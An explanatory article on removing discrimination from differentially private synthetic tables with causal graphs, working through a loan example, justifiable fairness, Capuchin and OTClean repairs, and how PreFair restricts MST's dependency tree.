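# Removing discrimination from synthetic data with causal graphs: PreFair, related methods and their assumptions

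## Synthetic tables, causal graphs and the routes discrimination can take

Synthetic data are artificial records used in place of real ones. An organisation fits a statistical model to a sensitive table of patients, loan applicants or census households, draws new rows from the model, and publishes only those rows. The new rows describe no particular person, but they keep the statistical patterns of the originals. If those patterns include discrimination, for instance by sex or race, a predictive model trained on the synthetic rows can also discriminate.

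Several research groups have therefore built generators that deliberately leave out some patterns. For example, *PreFair*, by Pujol, Gilad and Machanavajjhala, describes a generator that combines a privacy guarantee with justifiable fairness. Under this criterion, sex or race may influence an outcome only through columns that people accept as legitimate grounds. Deciding which patterns to leave out requires an account of how they arise, which most of this work expresses as a causal graph.

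### Why institutions publish synthetic tables

The statistician Donald Rubin proposed synthetic records in 1993 so that statistical offices could share individual-level files without exposing the people in them. Confidentiality is still the usual motive. *New Methods Help Fill Health Data Gaps while Protecting Privacy* (2025), from the US National Center for Health Statistics, compares ways of synthesising survey responses. Statistics Canada's *Statistical Methodology Research and Development Program Achievements, 2024/2025* recommends synthetic files for work with partners who are not allowed to see the confidential ones.

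An office could instead publish a list of averages and cross-tabulations, which is easier to protect. Hod and Canetti (2024), in *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births*, recount that they first offered Israel's Ministry of Health a fixed set of protected statistics, but its staff insisted on a file with one row per birth. The ministry released such a file in February 2024, with 165,915 synthetic births and six columns, including the mother's age and the newborn's weight. Researchers can open a file like this in their ordinary software and ask questions that nobody listed in advance. Synthetic data can also save time. Turner, Stoel and de Wolf (2026), in *Synthetic Data Terminology in Official Statistics*, cite a collaboration between Australian and Canadian hospitals that set up its synthetic-data analysis in one month, while a system that left the real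 records in place and sent the analysis to them took a year and a half to set up.

A synthetic table cannot support every analysis, because its generator keeps the patterns that its designer chose to model and loses or distorts others. For this reason, Turner and colleagues at Statistics Netherlands consider an all-purpose synthetic public file out of reach for now. They add that whoever picks the algorithm also decides which version of reality the file shows. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, treat that power as an opportunity, since a publisher who controls the generating process can edit it to keep a real-world disparity out of the published table.

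### How a good copy carries a disparity

Take 1,000 loan applicants and four yes/no columns. S is sex, with 1 for men and 0 for women. A is education, with 1 for a degree. X is postcode, with 1 for a well-off area. Y is the lender's decision, with 1 for approval. Half the applicants are men. A man has a degree with probability 0.6 and lives in a well-off area with probability 0.6; for a woman both probabilities are 0.4. Among people of the same sex, education and postcode are unrelated. The probability of approval is 0.2 + 0.3A + 0.3X. The expected counts are these:

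| Sex (S) | Education (A) | Postcode (X) | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 180 | 144 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 120 | 60 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 120 | 60 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 16 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 80 | 64 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 120 | 60 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 120 | 60 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 180 | 36 | 0.2 |

A marginal is a table of counts for one column or a small set of columns, ignoring the rest. The one-way marginal of sex is 500 men and 500 women. The two-way marginal of sex and approval is 280 approved men, 220 refused men, 220 approved women and 280 refused women. These counts give approval rates of 0.56 for men and 0.44 for women.

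Any generator that matches that two-way marginal reproduces the difference of 0.12 exactly, even if the rest of its output is inaccurate. Matching marginals is also a large part of how developers judge generators. Golob and colleagues, like many others, measure fidelity by the distance between real and synthetic marginals over single columns and pairs of columns. Deleting the sex column before publication does not help much, because the approval rate in each row depends only on education and postcode. A lender who learned those rates from the published file and applied them to real applicants would still give men an average score of 0.56 and women 0.44.

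According to *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026), ordinary synthesis aims to learn the distribution of the real data, while fair synthesis, in most of the literature, aims to learn a different one, in which certain columns are independent although they are not in the real data. Fair synthesis of this kind therefore gives up some fidelity by design.

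A poor copy of the data is no safer than a faithful one, because the generator's errors can fall unevenly on groups. Andrey and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. For example, the model may be too simple for one group's patterns but adequate for another's, and statistics for a small group are less reliable. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, also warn that synthetic data can amplify a bias as well as replicate it. A disparity in a synthetic table may therefore come from the world, the generator, or both, and the causal methods target the part that comes from the world.

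### Differential privacy

Artificial rows do not protect anyone by themselves, since a model can memorise the records it learned from. Many publishers therefore add differential privacy, a limit on how much one person's record can change the output. Let M be a randomised procedure, and let D and D′ be two tables that differ in one record. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every set O of possible outputs,

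P(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ O).

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. The standard way to meet the condition is to add random noise to counts. For a single count at ε = 1, noise of typically about one person is enough, so the count of 280 approved men might become 279 or 282. Each further query of the real data uses more of the budget, because the ε's add up. Computations on the noisy answers use no more of it, so a publisher can generate any number of synthetic rows from them. The Israeli release used ε = 9.98, which allows a factor of about 21,600 in the inequality. Hod and Canetti concede that this is a very weak promise against a worst-case attacker, and rely on evidence that the release withstands realistic ones.

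The privacy budget also prevents a publisher from measuring every combination of columns accurately. Hod and Canetti cite a theoretical result that no efficient private method can preserve even all two-way marginals in general. A private generator therefore has to select which marginals to measure, and its designer can use that selection to impose fairness.

### Column roles and two measures of disparity

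Whether the 0.12 difference is unfair depends on how one judges its sources, and that judgment can't be made from the counts alone. Before using the causal methods, the publisher has to assign roles to the columns.

- The protected attribute (S) is a column such as sex or race that should not influence the outcome except by permitted routes.
- The outcome (Y) is the column that a later model will predict, here loan approval.
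- An admissible attribute (A) is a column through which the publisher accepts the protected attribute's influence on the outcome as legitimate. In the loan table this is education.
- An inadmissible attribute (X) is any other column. If it carries information about the protected attribute, it is a proxy. Postcode is the classic case: a lender who refuses certain districts can exclude a racial group without ever recording race, the practice of redlining.

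These are moral or legal judgements, and researchers classify the same columns differently. Golob and colleagues ran their experiments with three role assignments on Adult, an extract of US census records used to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000. Occupation is admissible in two of the assignments and inadmissible in the third. None of the three treats marital status as admissible, but Pujol and colleagues do in an introductory example on the same data.

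With the roles in place, two numbers describe a disparity. The parity gap is the difference between the protected groups in the rate of positive predictions:

parity gap = | P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) |,

where Ŷ is the prediction of a model trained on the table. If a model predicts a high income for 50% of men and 17% of women, to use an example from Golob and colleagues, the gap is 0.33. For models that output a score, one can compare the groups' average scores instead, and the same subtraction on recorded outcomes measures the disparity in the table itself. For the loan table both give 0.12, if the model has learned the approval rates exactly. The measure ignores whether the predictions are correct, and it ignores every reason for the difference, good or bad.

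The conditional gap is the same difference measured among people with equal admissible attributes. The lender approved 204 of the 300 men with a degree (0.68) and 124 of the 200 women with a degree (0.62). Among applicants without a degree, the rates were 0.38 for men and 0.32 for women. The conditional gap given education is therefore 0.06 at both levels, half the parity gap.

### Reading a causal graph

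A causal graph has one node for each column and an arrow from one column to another wherever the first directly causes the second in the real world. It is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, because no sequence of arrows leads back to its start. A column's parents are the columns with arrows into it, and its descendants are all the columns that can be reached from it by following arrows. For the loan table, the arrows are S→A, S→X, A→Y and X→Y.

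The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out that a cause is "direct" only relative to the variables included, which here are the table's columns. For example, education may well affect approval through salary, which the table lacks. Leaving out an arrow makes a stronger claim than drawing one. By leaving out S→Y, the analyst asserts that the lender never reacts to sex itself, only to education and postcode.

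What connects such a drawing to actual counts is the Markov property: once the values of a column's parents are known, no other column except its own descendants helps to predict it. An equivalent statement is that the joint distribution of all the columns splits into one factor per column, each conditional on that column's parents. For the loan table,

P(S, A, X, Y) = P(S) × P(A | S) × P(X | S) × P(Y | A, X).

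The right-hand side needs nine numbers: one for sex, two each for education and postcode, and four for approval. An unrestricted distribution over four yes/no columns needs fifteen. The factorisation is also useful because, if a generator learns the factors separately, its designer can change one without changing the others.

The property can fail even when every arrow in the graph is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a common cause that is continuous but recorded only as "high" or "low". Its two effects then remain correlated within each category. This problem can arise in synthetic tables because publishers routinely group ages and weights into bands before synthesis.

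#### Chains, forks and colliders

The Markov property has a third equivalent form, which gives a rule, d-separation, for reading every implied independence off the graph. A path between two columns is any sequence of arrows that joins them, whichever way the arrows point, and three patterns determine whether association flows along it.

In a chain such as S→X→Y, S and Y are associated, but holding the middle column X fixed removes the association. Two chains connect sex to approval, one through education and one through postcode, so removing the association requires holding both columns fixed. Among applicants with a degree and a well-off postcode, for example, the approval rate is 0.8 for both men and women.

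In a fork, such as A←S→X, the middle column is a common cause of the other two, and holding it fixed also removes the association between them. In the whole table, 52% of applicants from well-off areas have a degree, compared with 48% of the others. Among men alone, the figure is 60% in both kinds of area.

A collider, such as A→Y←X, behaves the opposite way. The two causes have no association along this path until we hold their common effect fixed. Among approved men, 79% of those from poorer areas have a degree, compared with 71% of those from well-off areas, because a degree helps make up for a poorer postcode. Holding any descendant of the common effect fixed has a similar result.

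A set of columns blocks a path if it contains the middle column of a chain or fork on the path, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither that collider nor any of its descendants. If the set blocks every path between two columns, it d-separates them, and the Markov property then implies that they are independent given the set.

#### Faithfulness and causal sufficiency

Under the Markov property, every d-separation in the graph implies an independence in the data. Faithfulness is the converse assumption, that every independence in the data comes from a d-separation in the graph. It fails when influences cancel. Suppose the lender preferred poorer postcodes, with an approval probability of 0.5 + 0.3A − 0.3X. Men would gain 0.06 through education and lose 0.06 through postcode. Both groups would have an approval rate of 0.5, so the parity gap would be zero and sex would look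 unrelated to approval, although it influenced approval by two routes. Among people with equal education, men's approval rate would be 0.06 lower than women's.

Exact cancellation requires numbers to match perfectly. In linear models, this provably has probability zero if the coefficients come from a continuous distribution. However, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) note in *Causal Inference* that distributions close to a cancellation can make up a substantial share of all possible distributions, and an analyst cannot tell a near-cancellation from true independence in a finite table, especially one with privacy noise.

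Causal sufficiency is the assumption that no unrecorded variable is a common cause of two recorded columns. Parental wealth would violate this assumption here, since it plausibly affects both a person's education and where they live. Analysts who suspect such a cause draw a double-headed arrow between the two columns it affects.

Even when all of these assumptions hold, counts alone rarely determine the graph. If we reverse the arrow S→A in the loan table's graph, so that education causes sex, the graph still implies exactly the same independencies. Only knowledge from outside the table rules out the reversed graph. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) states more generally that many algorithms recover the class of graphs that share the same independencies, given unlimited data, the Markov property, faithfulness, causal sufficiency and the absence of cycles.

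#### Intervening on a column

A graph can summarize the independencies among variables without implying anything about causes, and Pujol and colleagues say that the graph inside their generator does only this. A causal graph also encodes assumptions about the effects of interventions.

Intervening on a column means setting its value from outside, regardless of what its usual causes would have produced. The notation for setting A to 1 is do(A = 1). In the graph, the intervention deletes the arrows into A. In the factorisation, it drops the factor P(A | S), sets A = 1 wherever A still appears, and otherwise leaves the remaining factors unchanged. Wang and colleagues use the term modularity for the assumption that the remaining factors stay the same.

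Setting a variable to a value can give a different result from observing that value. Among the 500 applicants who have a degree, the approval rate is 0.656. If an intervention gave everyone a degree, the rate would be 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65. The observed rate is slightly higher because degree holders are more often men, and 52% of degree holders live in well-off areas, compared with 50% of the whole population.

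For sex, conditioning and intervening give the same result in this table because no arrow points into S. Setting do(S = 1) gives 0.56 and do(S = 0) gives 0.44. It is much less clear what it would mean to set a real person's sex from outside. Wang and colleagues mention obesity as a classic example of a treatment too ill-defined for such questions, and sex and race are surely harder. Inside a generator the operation is at least precise, because the program passes a different value of S to the factors that use it.

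### The two routes in the loan table

The graph now accounts for the whole difference of 0.12. Men are 0.2 more likely than women to have a degree, and a degree adds 0.3 to the chance of approval, so the route S→A→Y contributes 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Men are also 0.2 more likely to live in a well-off area, which also adds 0.3 to the chance of approval, so the route S→X→Y contributes another 0.06. The difference divides exactly between the two routes because the effects of a degree and a well-off area add. If a degree counted for more in some areas than in others, part of the difference would come from the two acting together, and there would be no single right way to divide that part between the routes.

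Holding education fixed blocks the first route but not the second, so the conditional gap given education, 0.06, equals the part that runs through postcode. Applying the intervention do(A = 1) to everyone gives the same gap, with approval rates of 0.68 for men and 0.62 for women.

The fraction of the 0.12 difference that a publisher has to remove therefore depends on the column roles. If education is admissible and postcode is not, 0.06 of the difference is illegitimate and the repair should remove it, while keeping the 0.06 that runs through education. A publisher who also accepted postcode as a fair measure of credit risk would have nothing to repair, because men and women with the same education and postcode already have equal approval rates. A publisher who accepted neither column would have to remove the full 0.12.

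## Justifiable fairness and the repair of existing data

PreFair takes its definition of fairness from *Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019), which involved neither privacy nor synthetic data. *Capuchin* aims to repair a table of real records, by inserting and deleting rows, so that any accurate model trained on it would be fair. This requires a criterion that allows the influence of sex through a column like education but rules it out through a column like postcode.

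### K-fairness and justifiable fairness

Let K be any set of columns that leaves out the protected attribute and the outcome. A decision process is K-fair if, for every combination of values k and every outcome y,

P(Y = y | do(S = 0), do(K = k)) = P(Y = y | do(S = 1), do(K = k)).

K-fairness means that if we fix the columns in K from outside and then switch S, the distribution of the outcome stays the same. Whether a lender is fair in this sense depends on K. In the loan table, once we fix both education and postcode, men and women have equal approval rates at every setting, so the lender is {A, X}-fair. If we fix only education, the gap of 0.06 that runs through postcode remains, so the lender is not {A}-fair.

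Justifiable fairness requires K-fairness for every K that contains all the admissible attributes. If education is the only admissible attribute, the sets to check are {A} and {A, X}, and the lender fails at {A}. If postcode is also admissible, the only set to check is {A, X}, and the lender passes. With no admissible attributes, K-fairness must hold for every set of columns, including the empty set. Salimi and colleagues call this case interventional fairness and consider it too restrictive in practice.

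Checking the larger sets matters because discrimination can cancel out in the aggregate. Salimi and colleagues imagine a college with two equally popular departments, one of which admits only qualified men and the other only qualified women. The college admits the same share of each sex, so it passes when K is empty, but fixing the department exposes the discrimination.

The criterion compares groups, so it can miss unfairness to individuals. Suppose a hidden coin toss for each applicant decides whether the office will accept that applicant only if he is a man or only if she is a woman. Half of each group gets in, so the process is interventionally fair, but every decision would have been reversed if the applicant's sex had been different.

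Salimi and colleagues define justifiable fairness for the output of an algorithm, but a publisher controls only the outcome column of a table. To connect the two, they assume a "reasonable classifier", whose predicted probabilities are close to those in its training data. Pujol and colleagues make the same assumption and extend the criterion to several outcome columns, because releasing a separate table for each prediction task would use more of the privacy budget.

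### The graph theorem

With a causal graph, justifiable fairness can be established without checking each set K separately. Salimi and colleagues prove that a process is justifiably fair if every directed path from S to Y passes through an admissible attribute. Fixing K deletes all arrows into the columns of K. Because K contains every admissible attribute, this intervention breaks every directed path from S to Y, so switching S can no longer change Y.

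This direction of the theorem does not need faithfulness, but the converse, that an open path implies unfairness, does. To prove the converse, Salimi and colleagues take a path that avoids the admissible attributes, fix every column that is not on it, and use faithfulness to conclude that S and Y are still associated along the path. They also assume that nothing in the graph causes S.

Two inadmissible routes whose effects cancel still violate the definition, because it covers so many sets K that fixing one route exposes the effect of the other. An effect can still vanish within a single route. Suppose postcode had three values, sex shifted people only between two poorer districts, and the lender treated those two alike. The graph would contain the path S→X→Y, but sex would have no effect on approval through that path. This matters little for a publisher, since the guarantee relies on the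 direction that holds without faithfulness.

The theorem also implies that a college can be justifiably fair even if its conditional gap is not zero. In another invented college, gender and qualifications both affect which department people apply to, and qualifications also decide admission. One department admits 100% of its male applicants and 80% of its female applicants; the other admits 44.4% and 20%. The only directed path from gender to admission runs through the department, so the college is justifiably fair if the department is admissible. The conditional gap arises because department is a collider, which makes gender and qualifications associated among people observed in the same department. Assigning people to a department by intervention does not create this association.

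Later work does not always distinguish between the two criteria. *Structure Selection for Fairness-Constrained Differentially Private Data Synthesis* (Ghahramanpour and Milani, 2026) expresses the fairness requirement as independence of the outcome and the protected attribute given the admissible attributes, a condition this college violates. In the loan table, the two criteria give the same result because sex is the only cause of education there.

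### A condition that needs no graph

Few publishers know the causal graph of their table, so Salimi and colleagues give a condition that publishers can check on the data alone. A model is justifiably fair if the Markov boundary of its output contains only admissible attributes. The Markov boundary of an outcome is the smallest set of columns that, once known, makes all other columns useless for predicting it. For loan approval, this set is {A, X}. The proof assumes that the data obey the Markov property of some causal graph, but it doesn't require knowing the graph or, again, assuming faithfulness.

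For training data, this leads to a simple rule. Given the admissible attributes, the outcome must be independent of all the other columns taken together. In the repairs that Salimi and colleagues carry out, those other columns include the protected attribute:

Y ⊥ (S, X) | A,

where ⊥ means "is independent of". A reasonable classifier trained on such a table learns to predict from the admissible attributes only. The publisher has to sort the columns into admissible and inadmissible, but does not have to draw any arrows.

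The rule is stricter than justifiable fairness. If men and women were equally likely to live in well-off areas, sex would not influence approval through postcode, and the loan table would already be justifiably fair. The table would still break the rule, because postcode predicts approval. In the college where qualifications decide admission, the rule would also remove the predictive value of qualifications unless someone had declared them admissible.

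A model builder could achieve the same fairness by training only on the admissible columns. Salimi and colleagues point out that this does not help an organisation releasing data, because it has to include all the columns.

### Repairing the rows

Salimi and colleagues define a minimal repair as one that satisfies the rule with the fewest inserted and deleted rows. To find one, they start with tables without duplicate rows, where the rule becomes a constraint known in database theory as a multivalued dependency. Within each group of people with the same admissible attributes, every outcome found in the group must appear with every combination of the other columns found there. If one of these rows is missing, the repair can either insert it or delete a row that makes it necessary.

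Real tables contain duplicate rows, and the number of copies matters, so Capuchin numbers the copies of each row and treats the number as an extra column. It assigns a yes/no variable to every row that might appear in the repaired table and writes two kinds of logical clause. Hard clauses enforce the dependency by requiring that if two particular rows are present, a particular third row is present too. Soft clauses favor keeping each original row and leaving out each new one. A MaxSAT solver then looks for an assignment that satisfies all the hard clauses and as many soft clauses as possible.

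Numbering the copies imposes a somewhat stricter condition than independence. In one of the paper's examples, the counts for one value of a column change from 3 and 2 to 2 and 2, and the counts for another value change from 2 and 0 to 1 and 1. This changes three rows, although deleting the two rows with the second value would have been enough to remove the dependence.

Capuchin's other approach works directly on counts. For each level of education, it arranges the loan table's counts in a matrix with one row for each combination of sex and postcode and one column for each decision. The rule holds exactly when each matrix has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of the same row. Matrix factorisation finds a rank-one matrix close to the original. A simpler variant, independent coupling, keeps the row totals and gives every row the overall approval rate for that level of education.

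For the 500 applicants with a degree, independent coupling and the minimal repair give quite different tables:

| Applicants with a degree | Original approvals | After independent coupling | After the minimal repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, well-off area | 144 of 180 | 118.08 of 180 | 144 of 180 |
| Men, poorer area | 60 of 120 | 78.72 of 120 | 60 of 75 |
| Women, well-off area | 64 of 80 | 52.48 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
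| Women, poorer area | 60 of 120 | 78.72 of 120 | 60 of 75 |

Independent coupling gives every degree holder an approval rate of 0.656 and everyone else a rate of 0.344. The conditional gap falls to zero and the parity gap to 0.0624. The parity gap is slightly larger than the 0.06 that runs through education because degree holders live in well-off areas a little more often, and the repaired data include that advantage in the effect of a degree.

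The minimal repair deletes 90 refused applicants with a degree and 90 approved applicants without one. Approval rates become 0.8 with a degree and 0.2 without. The conditional gap is again zero, but a degree now seems to matter twice as much as before, and the parity gap grows from 0.12 to 0.146. Both tables are justifiably fair. The criterion does not limit how strongly an admissible attribute may affect the outcome, so a repair can satisfy it and still widen the overall disparity.

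### Results on real data

The main experiment used the Adult census extract. Salimi and colleagues treated gender as protected, marital status as inadmissible, and attributes such as occupation, education, age and working hours as admissible. They distrusted marital status because the income column reports household income for married people, and the data contain more married men than married women. They repaired the training data but not the test data, and trained three types of model.

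Salimi and colleagues measure discrimination with an odds ratio between the groups among people with equal admissible attributes, where 1 means no difference. In the loan table, a woman's odds of approval are 0.77 times those of a man with the same education. All the repairs brought this ratio closer to 1 on Adult. The most flexible one, which gives the MaxSAT solver only a small fraction of the hard clauses, removed almost half of the discrimination and lowered accuracy by 1%. In most cases the remaining discrimination was not statistically significant. The repairs were about as fair as dropping gender and marital status altogether, with much higher accuracy, which Salimi and colleagues attribute to enforcing the independence only approximately. The accuracy figures therefore apply to tables that do not satisfy the independence exactly.

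They also used COMPAS, a dataset of offenders in Broward County, Florida, with race as the protected attribute and reoffending as the outcome. On this dataset, they tested two older methods that aim for demographic parity, meaning a parity gap of zero. Both narrowed the overall gap but increased the disparity among people with similar criminal records, though the increase was not always significant.

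Pirhadi, Moslemi and colleagues (2024), in *OTClean*, criticise Capuchin for not measuring how far a repair distorts the distribution of the data. Their method uses optimal transport, which assigns a penalty to changing one record into another and finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the lowest total penalty. It edits values instead of adding and removing rows. Solving the problem exactly is too slow for large tables, so they alternate between two approximate steps, one that keeps the total penalty low and one that restores the independence.

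In their fairness tests, they require the inadmissible columns to be independent of the protected attribute given the admissible ones, which differs from Capuchin's rule. In the loan table, the smallest such repair would give a well-off postcode to 40 women with a degree and a poorer one to 40 men without one. Postcode could then still predict approval. This repair does not protect a published table enough, because the approval column would keep its conditional gap of 0.06, and a model trained with sex as an input could still learn to use it.

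On Adult and COMPAS, Pirhadi and colleagues report models at least as fair as Capuchin's and better at ranking people by risk or income. Their method took about 20 minutes on Adult, compared with about one minute for Capuchin's matrix methods.

Both systems read the real records without any privacy limit. A publisher could run such a repair on the output of a private generator, but Ghahramanpour and Milani argue against this because the generator would use part of its privacy budget to measure links that the repair then removes, and the repair would work from counts distorted by noise. PreFair instead builds the criterion into the generator by restricting the tree of column pairs that it measures.

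### How the criterion compares with others

Salimi and colleagues discuss most of the definitions that compete with justifiable fairness. Kilbertus and co-authors proposed another, the absence of unresolved discrimination, in 2017. The last column of the table shows the result of applying each definition to the loan table after independent coupling, when sex affects approval only through education.

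| Criterion | What it requires | Does it need arrow directions? | Repaired loan table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Equal rates of positive outcomes in both groups | No | Fails, with a gap of 0.0624 |
| Conditional fairness | Equal rates among people with equal admissible attributes | No | Passes |
| Justifiable fairness | No effect of S on Y under any intervention that fixes at least the admissible attributes | Yes, though the Markov boundary offers a sufficient test without them | Passes |
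| No unresolved discrimination | Every directed path from S to Y passes through an admissible attribute | Yes | Passes |
| Path-specific fairness | Changing S along forbidden paths only leaves the expected decision the same | Yes, and usually further assumptions about how each column responds to its causes | Passes if only the postcode route is forbidden |
| Counterfactual fairness | Changing S for a given person, with all the consequences, leaves the expected decision the same | Yes, and assumptions about each person's unrecorded traits | Fails, because the education route remains |

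A causal graph has no unresolved discrimination exactly when it meets the path condition in Salimi and colleagues' theorem. This condition guarantees justifiable fairness, which is defined in terms of probabilities. Salimi and colleagues prefer justifiable fairness to path-specific and counterfactual fairness because it can be tested with data. The effects of standard interventions can be estimated if the graph is known and complete, but no dataset shows what would have happened to the same person with a different sex.

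### The objection from consequences

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) argue that causal definitions of fairness make bad rules for decisions. Their example is a college that can admit a limited share of its applicants and wants both graduates and a diverse student body. They simulated 100,000 applicants whose race affects their educational opportunities, which in turn affect their preparation and test scores. For each causal definition in the study, the best policy that satisfied it produced fewer graduates and less diversity than some other policy within the same admissions limit.

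They then prove that this result holds beyond the simulation. The proof concerns decision makers who agree on how to rank applicants within each group and on which applicants are worth admitting, but who weight diversity differently. For almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies path-specific or counterfactual fairness has a feasible alternative that all of these decision makers would prefer.

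A further theorem is that the strictest version of path-specific fairness, which must hold among applicants with identical recorded columns, forces the college in the example to admit everyone with the same probability. For the applicants with the highest chance of admission, the definition requires this chance to equal the average of the chances they would have had with the test scores that a different race might have given them. An average can equal the highest possible value only if every value in it equals that maximum, so if every score is possible in the counterfactual world, the college has to ignore scores. The argument fails if changing race would shift everyone's score by the same fixed amount, a case Nilforoshan and colleagues consider unrealistic.

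Justifiable fairness is not among the definitions they study, and the lottery result does not carry over directly. If education is admissible, a lender who approves everyone with a degree is justifiably fair without using a lottery. But a similar restriction appears in the loan table. Among people with the same education, men still live in well-off areas more often, so any rule that favoured one kind of area would favour one sex. A justifiably fair rule can therefore depend only on education. If education were inadmissible too, the same reasoning would exclude it, leaving only a lottery.

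The argument about waste carries over better. Suppose the probabilities in the loan table were chances of repayment, and the lender could make 500 loans. The justifiably fair rule with the most expected repayments lends to all 500 degree holders. Of these borrowers, 200 are women and 328 are expected to repay. The lender could instead choose the 260 applicants who have both a degree and a well-off postcode, and the 240 women who have exactly one of the two. The expected number of repayments is again 328, but 320 of the borrowers are women. A lender who cares at all about including women would prefer this alternative, although Nilforoshan and colleagues' theorem does not cover a table this coarse, since it assumes that the value of applicants varies continuously.

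That alternative uses sex openly, and anti-discrimination law may forbid it. Nilforoshan and colleagues propose that decision makers state how much they value diversity and then choose the policy with the best expected results. A publisher who enforces justifiable fairness in a released table makes it harder for later users to choose such a policy, because a table repaired by Capuchin's rule no longer shows which postcodes are associated with repayment.

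## How PreFair builds a private table from a restricted dependency tree

PreFair modifies a private generator called MST, short for maximum spanning tree. McKenna, Miklau and Sheldon (2021), in *Winning the NIST Contest*, developed MST from the program that won the last round of a 2018 synthetic-data competition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organised the competition, which used 1940 census records with 98 columns. Those columns allow about 5 × 10²⁰⁵ different rows, too many to count the people matching each one, so MST measures marginals of one and two columns and builds the whole table from them.

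The winning program used public records from another state to choose its marginals. MST chooses them from the private records, which uses part of the privacy budget. McKenna and colleagues later ran MST through the contest's scoring script and found that it would also have come first.

### Noisy counts for single columns

MST adds normally distributed noise to its counts, which requires a slightly weaker form of differential privacy. This form adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality that defines differential privacy. Roughly, the bound set by ε may fail with probability δ. In the contest, δ was about 2 × 10⁻¹².

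To add up the cost of many steps, McKenna and colleagues convert the budget to another unit, ρ, which gives a tighter total than adding the ε's. Ghahramanpour and Milani use the conversion

ρ = (√(ln(1/δ) + ε) − √ln(1/δ))².

MST uses a third of the privacy budget ρ to measure single columns, a third to choose pairs of columns and a third to measure the chosen pairs. Adding or removing one person changes one count in each marginal by one. If MST measures k marginals together with equal weight, each count needs noise with a standard deviation of √(3k/(2ρ)).

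For the loan table with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ρ is about 0.0175. Each count in the four one-way marginals then receives noise with a standard deviation of about 19 people, so the 500 men might appear as 481 or 515. In larger tables, many values are rare. To keep the later steps manageable, MST merges every value whose noisy count is below three standard deviations of the noise into a category called "other".

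### Choosing a tree of pairs

MST next scores every pair of columns by its distance from independence. It computes the two-way marginal the pair would have if the columns were independent, then adds up the absolute differences from the true marginal over all cells. In the loan table, 500 people have a degree and 500 were approved, so 250 degree holders would have been approved if the two columns were independent. The true number is 328. Each of the four cells is off by 78, so the score is 312, or 0.312 as a share of the 1,000 applicants.

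Without noise, the scores are 0.312 for both education–approval (A–Y) and postcode–approval (X–Y), 0.2 for both sex–education (S–A) and sex–postcode (S–X), 0.12 for sex–approval (S–Y), and 0.04 for education–postcode (A–X).

A classical method by Chow and Liu scores pairs by mutual information instead:

I(A; Y) = Σ P(a, y) × log [P(a, y) / (P(a) P(y))],

where the sum runs over all values of the two columns. The tree with the highest total mutual information gives the tree-shaped distribution closest to the original. However, one person's record can change mutual information by a relatively large amount, so a private choice based on it would need a lot of noise. One record changes the count of 312 by at most one.

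A spanning tree connects all the columns without forming a loop, so for d columns it contains d − 1 pairs. Kruskal's algorithm builds the tree with the highest total score by repeatedly adding the highest-scoring pair that joins two parts not yet connected. Always taking the highest score would reveal something about the records, so MST picks the pair at random with the exponential mechanism. A pair with score q, counted in people, has a probability proportional to

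exp(ε′q / 2), where ε′ = √(8ρ / (3(d − 1))).

At ε = 1, the first pair chosen from the loan table has a 99.9% chance of being one of the two pairs that score 312. At ε = 0.1, this chance drops to 58%, because the noise hides much of the difference between 312 and 200. Noise affects the choice less in larger tables. On Arizona's census records, the trees that MST chose at ε = 0.3 had a total mutual information of 70.5, compared with 73.6 for the best possible tree and 8.6 for a random one.

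The result is a dependency tree, which records only which pairs the generator will measure. For the loan table, MST selects A–Y and X–Y and then needs one more pair to connect sex. S–A and S–X have equal scores, and MST has no rule that favours the fairer tree, so the choice between them is random. If it selects S–A, the synthetic data will have no conditional gap given education. If it selects S–X, the tree will preserve the forbidden route through postcode, and the gap will be 0.056, almost the original 0.06.

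### Fitting the model and writing the rows

MST uses the last third of the privacy budget to measure the two-way marginals of the chosen pairs. For the three pairs in a loan table's tree, the noise is about 16 people per count at ε = 1. After this step, the generator uses only noisy counts.

The noisy counts usually contradict each other. In an example by McKenna and colleagues with 1,000 census records, the marginal of sex and labour-force status implied that 443 people had one particular status, while the marginal of status and schooling implied 458. Noise had also turned a count of 23 women into −21. A program called Private-PGM reconciles such counts by finding a distribution P whose marginals come as close to them as possible. It minimises

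Σ ‖M_C(P) − y_C‖²,

where C runs over the measured sets of columns, M_C(P) is the marginal that P implies, and y_C is the noisy one. In the example, it settled on 437 people and raised the negative count to zero. The reconciled marginals were closer to the truth than the noisy ones.

Many distributions can fit the counts equally well. In *Graphical-model based estimation and inference for differential privacy* (2019), the same three researchers show that Private-PGM selects the one with the highest entropy, which adds no association beyond what the measured marginals require. This distribution has a simple form. As *Relaxed Marginal Consistency for Differentially Private Query Answering* (2021) explains, the probability of a row is proportional to a product of factors, one for each measured set of columns. For a tree made up of A–Y, S–A and S–X, the product reduces to

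P(S) × P(A | S) × P(X | S) × P(Y | A).

Approval depends on education alone here, because the generator measured no other pair that includes approval. McKenna and colleagues stress that such independences result from the choice of marginals, not from anyone's belief about the data. In ordinary synthesis they are a loss of detail, but PreFair relies on them for fairness. Noise alters the numbers in the factors but not the list of factors, so the independences hold exactly in the fitted distribution at any ε.

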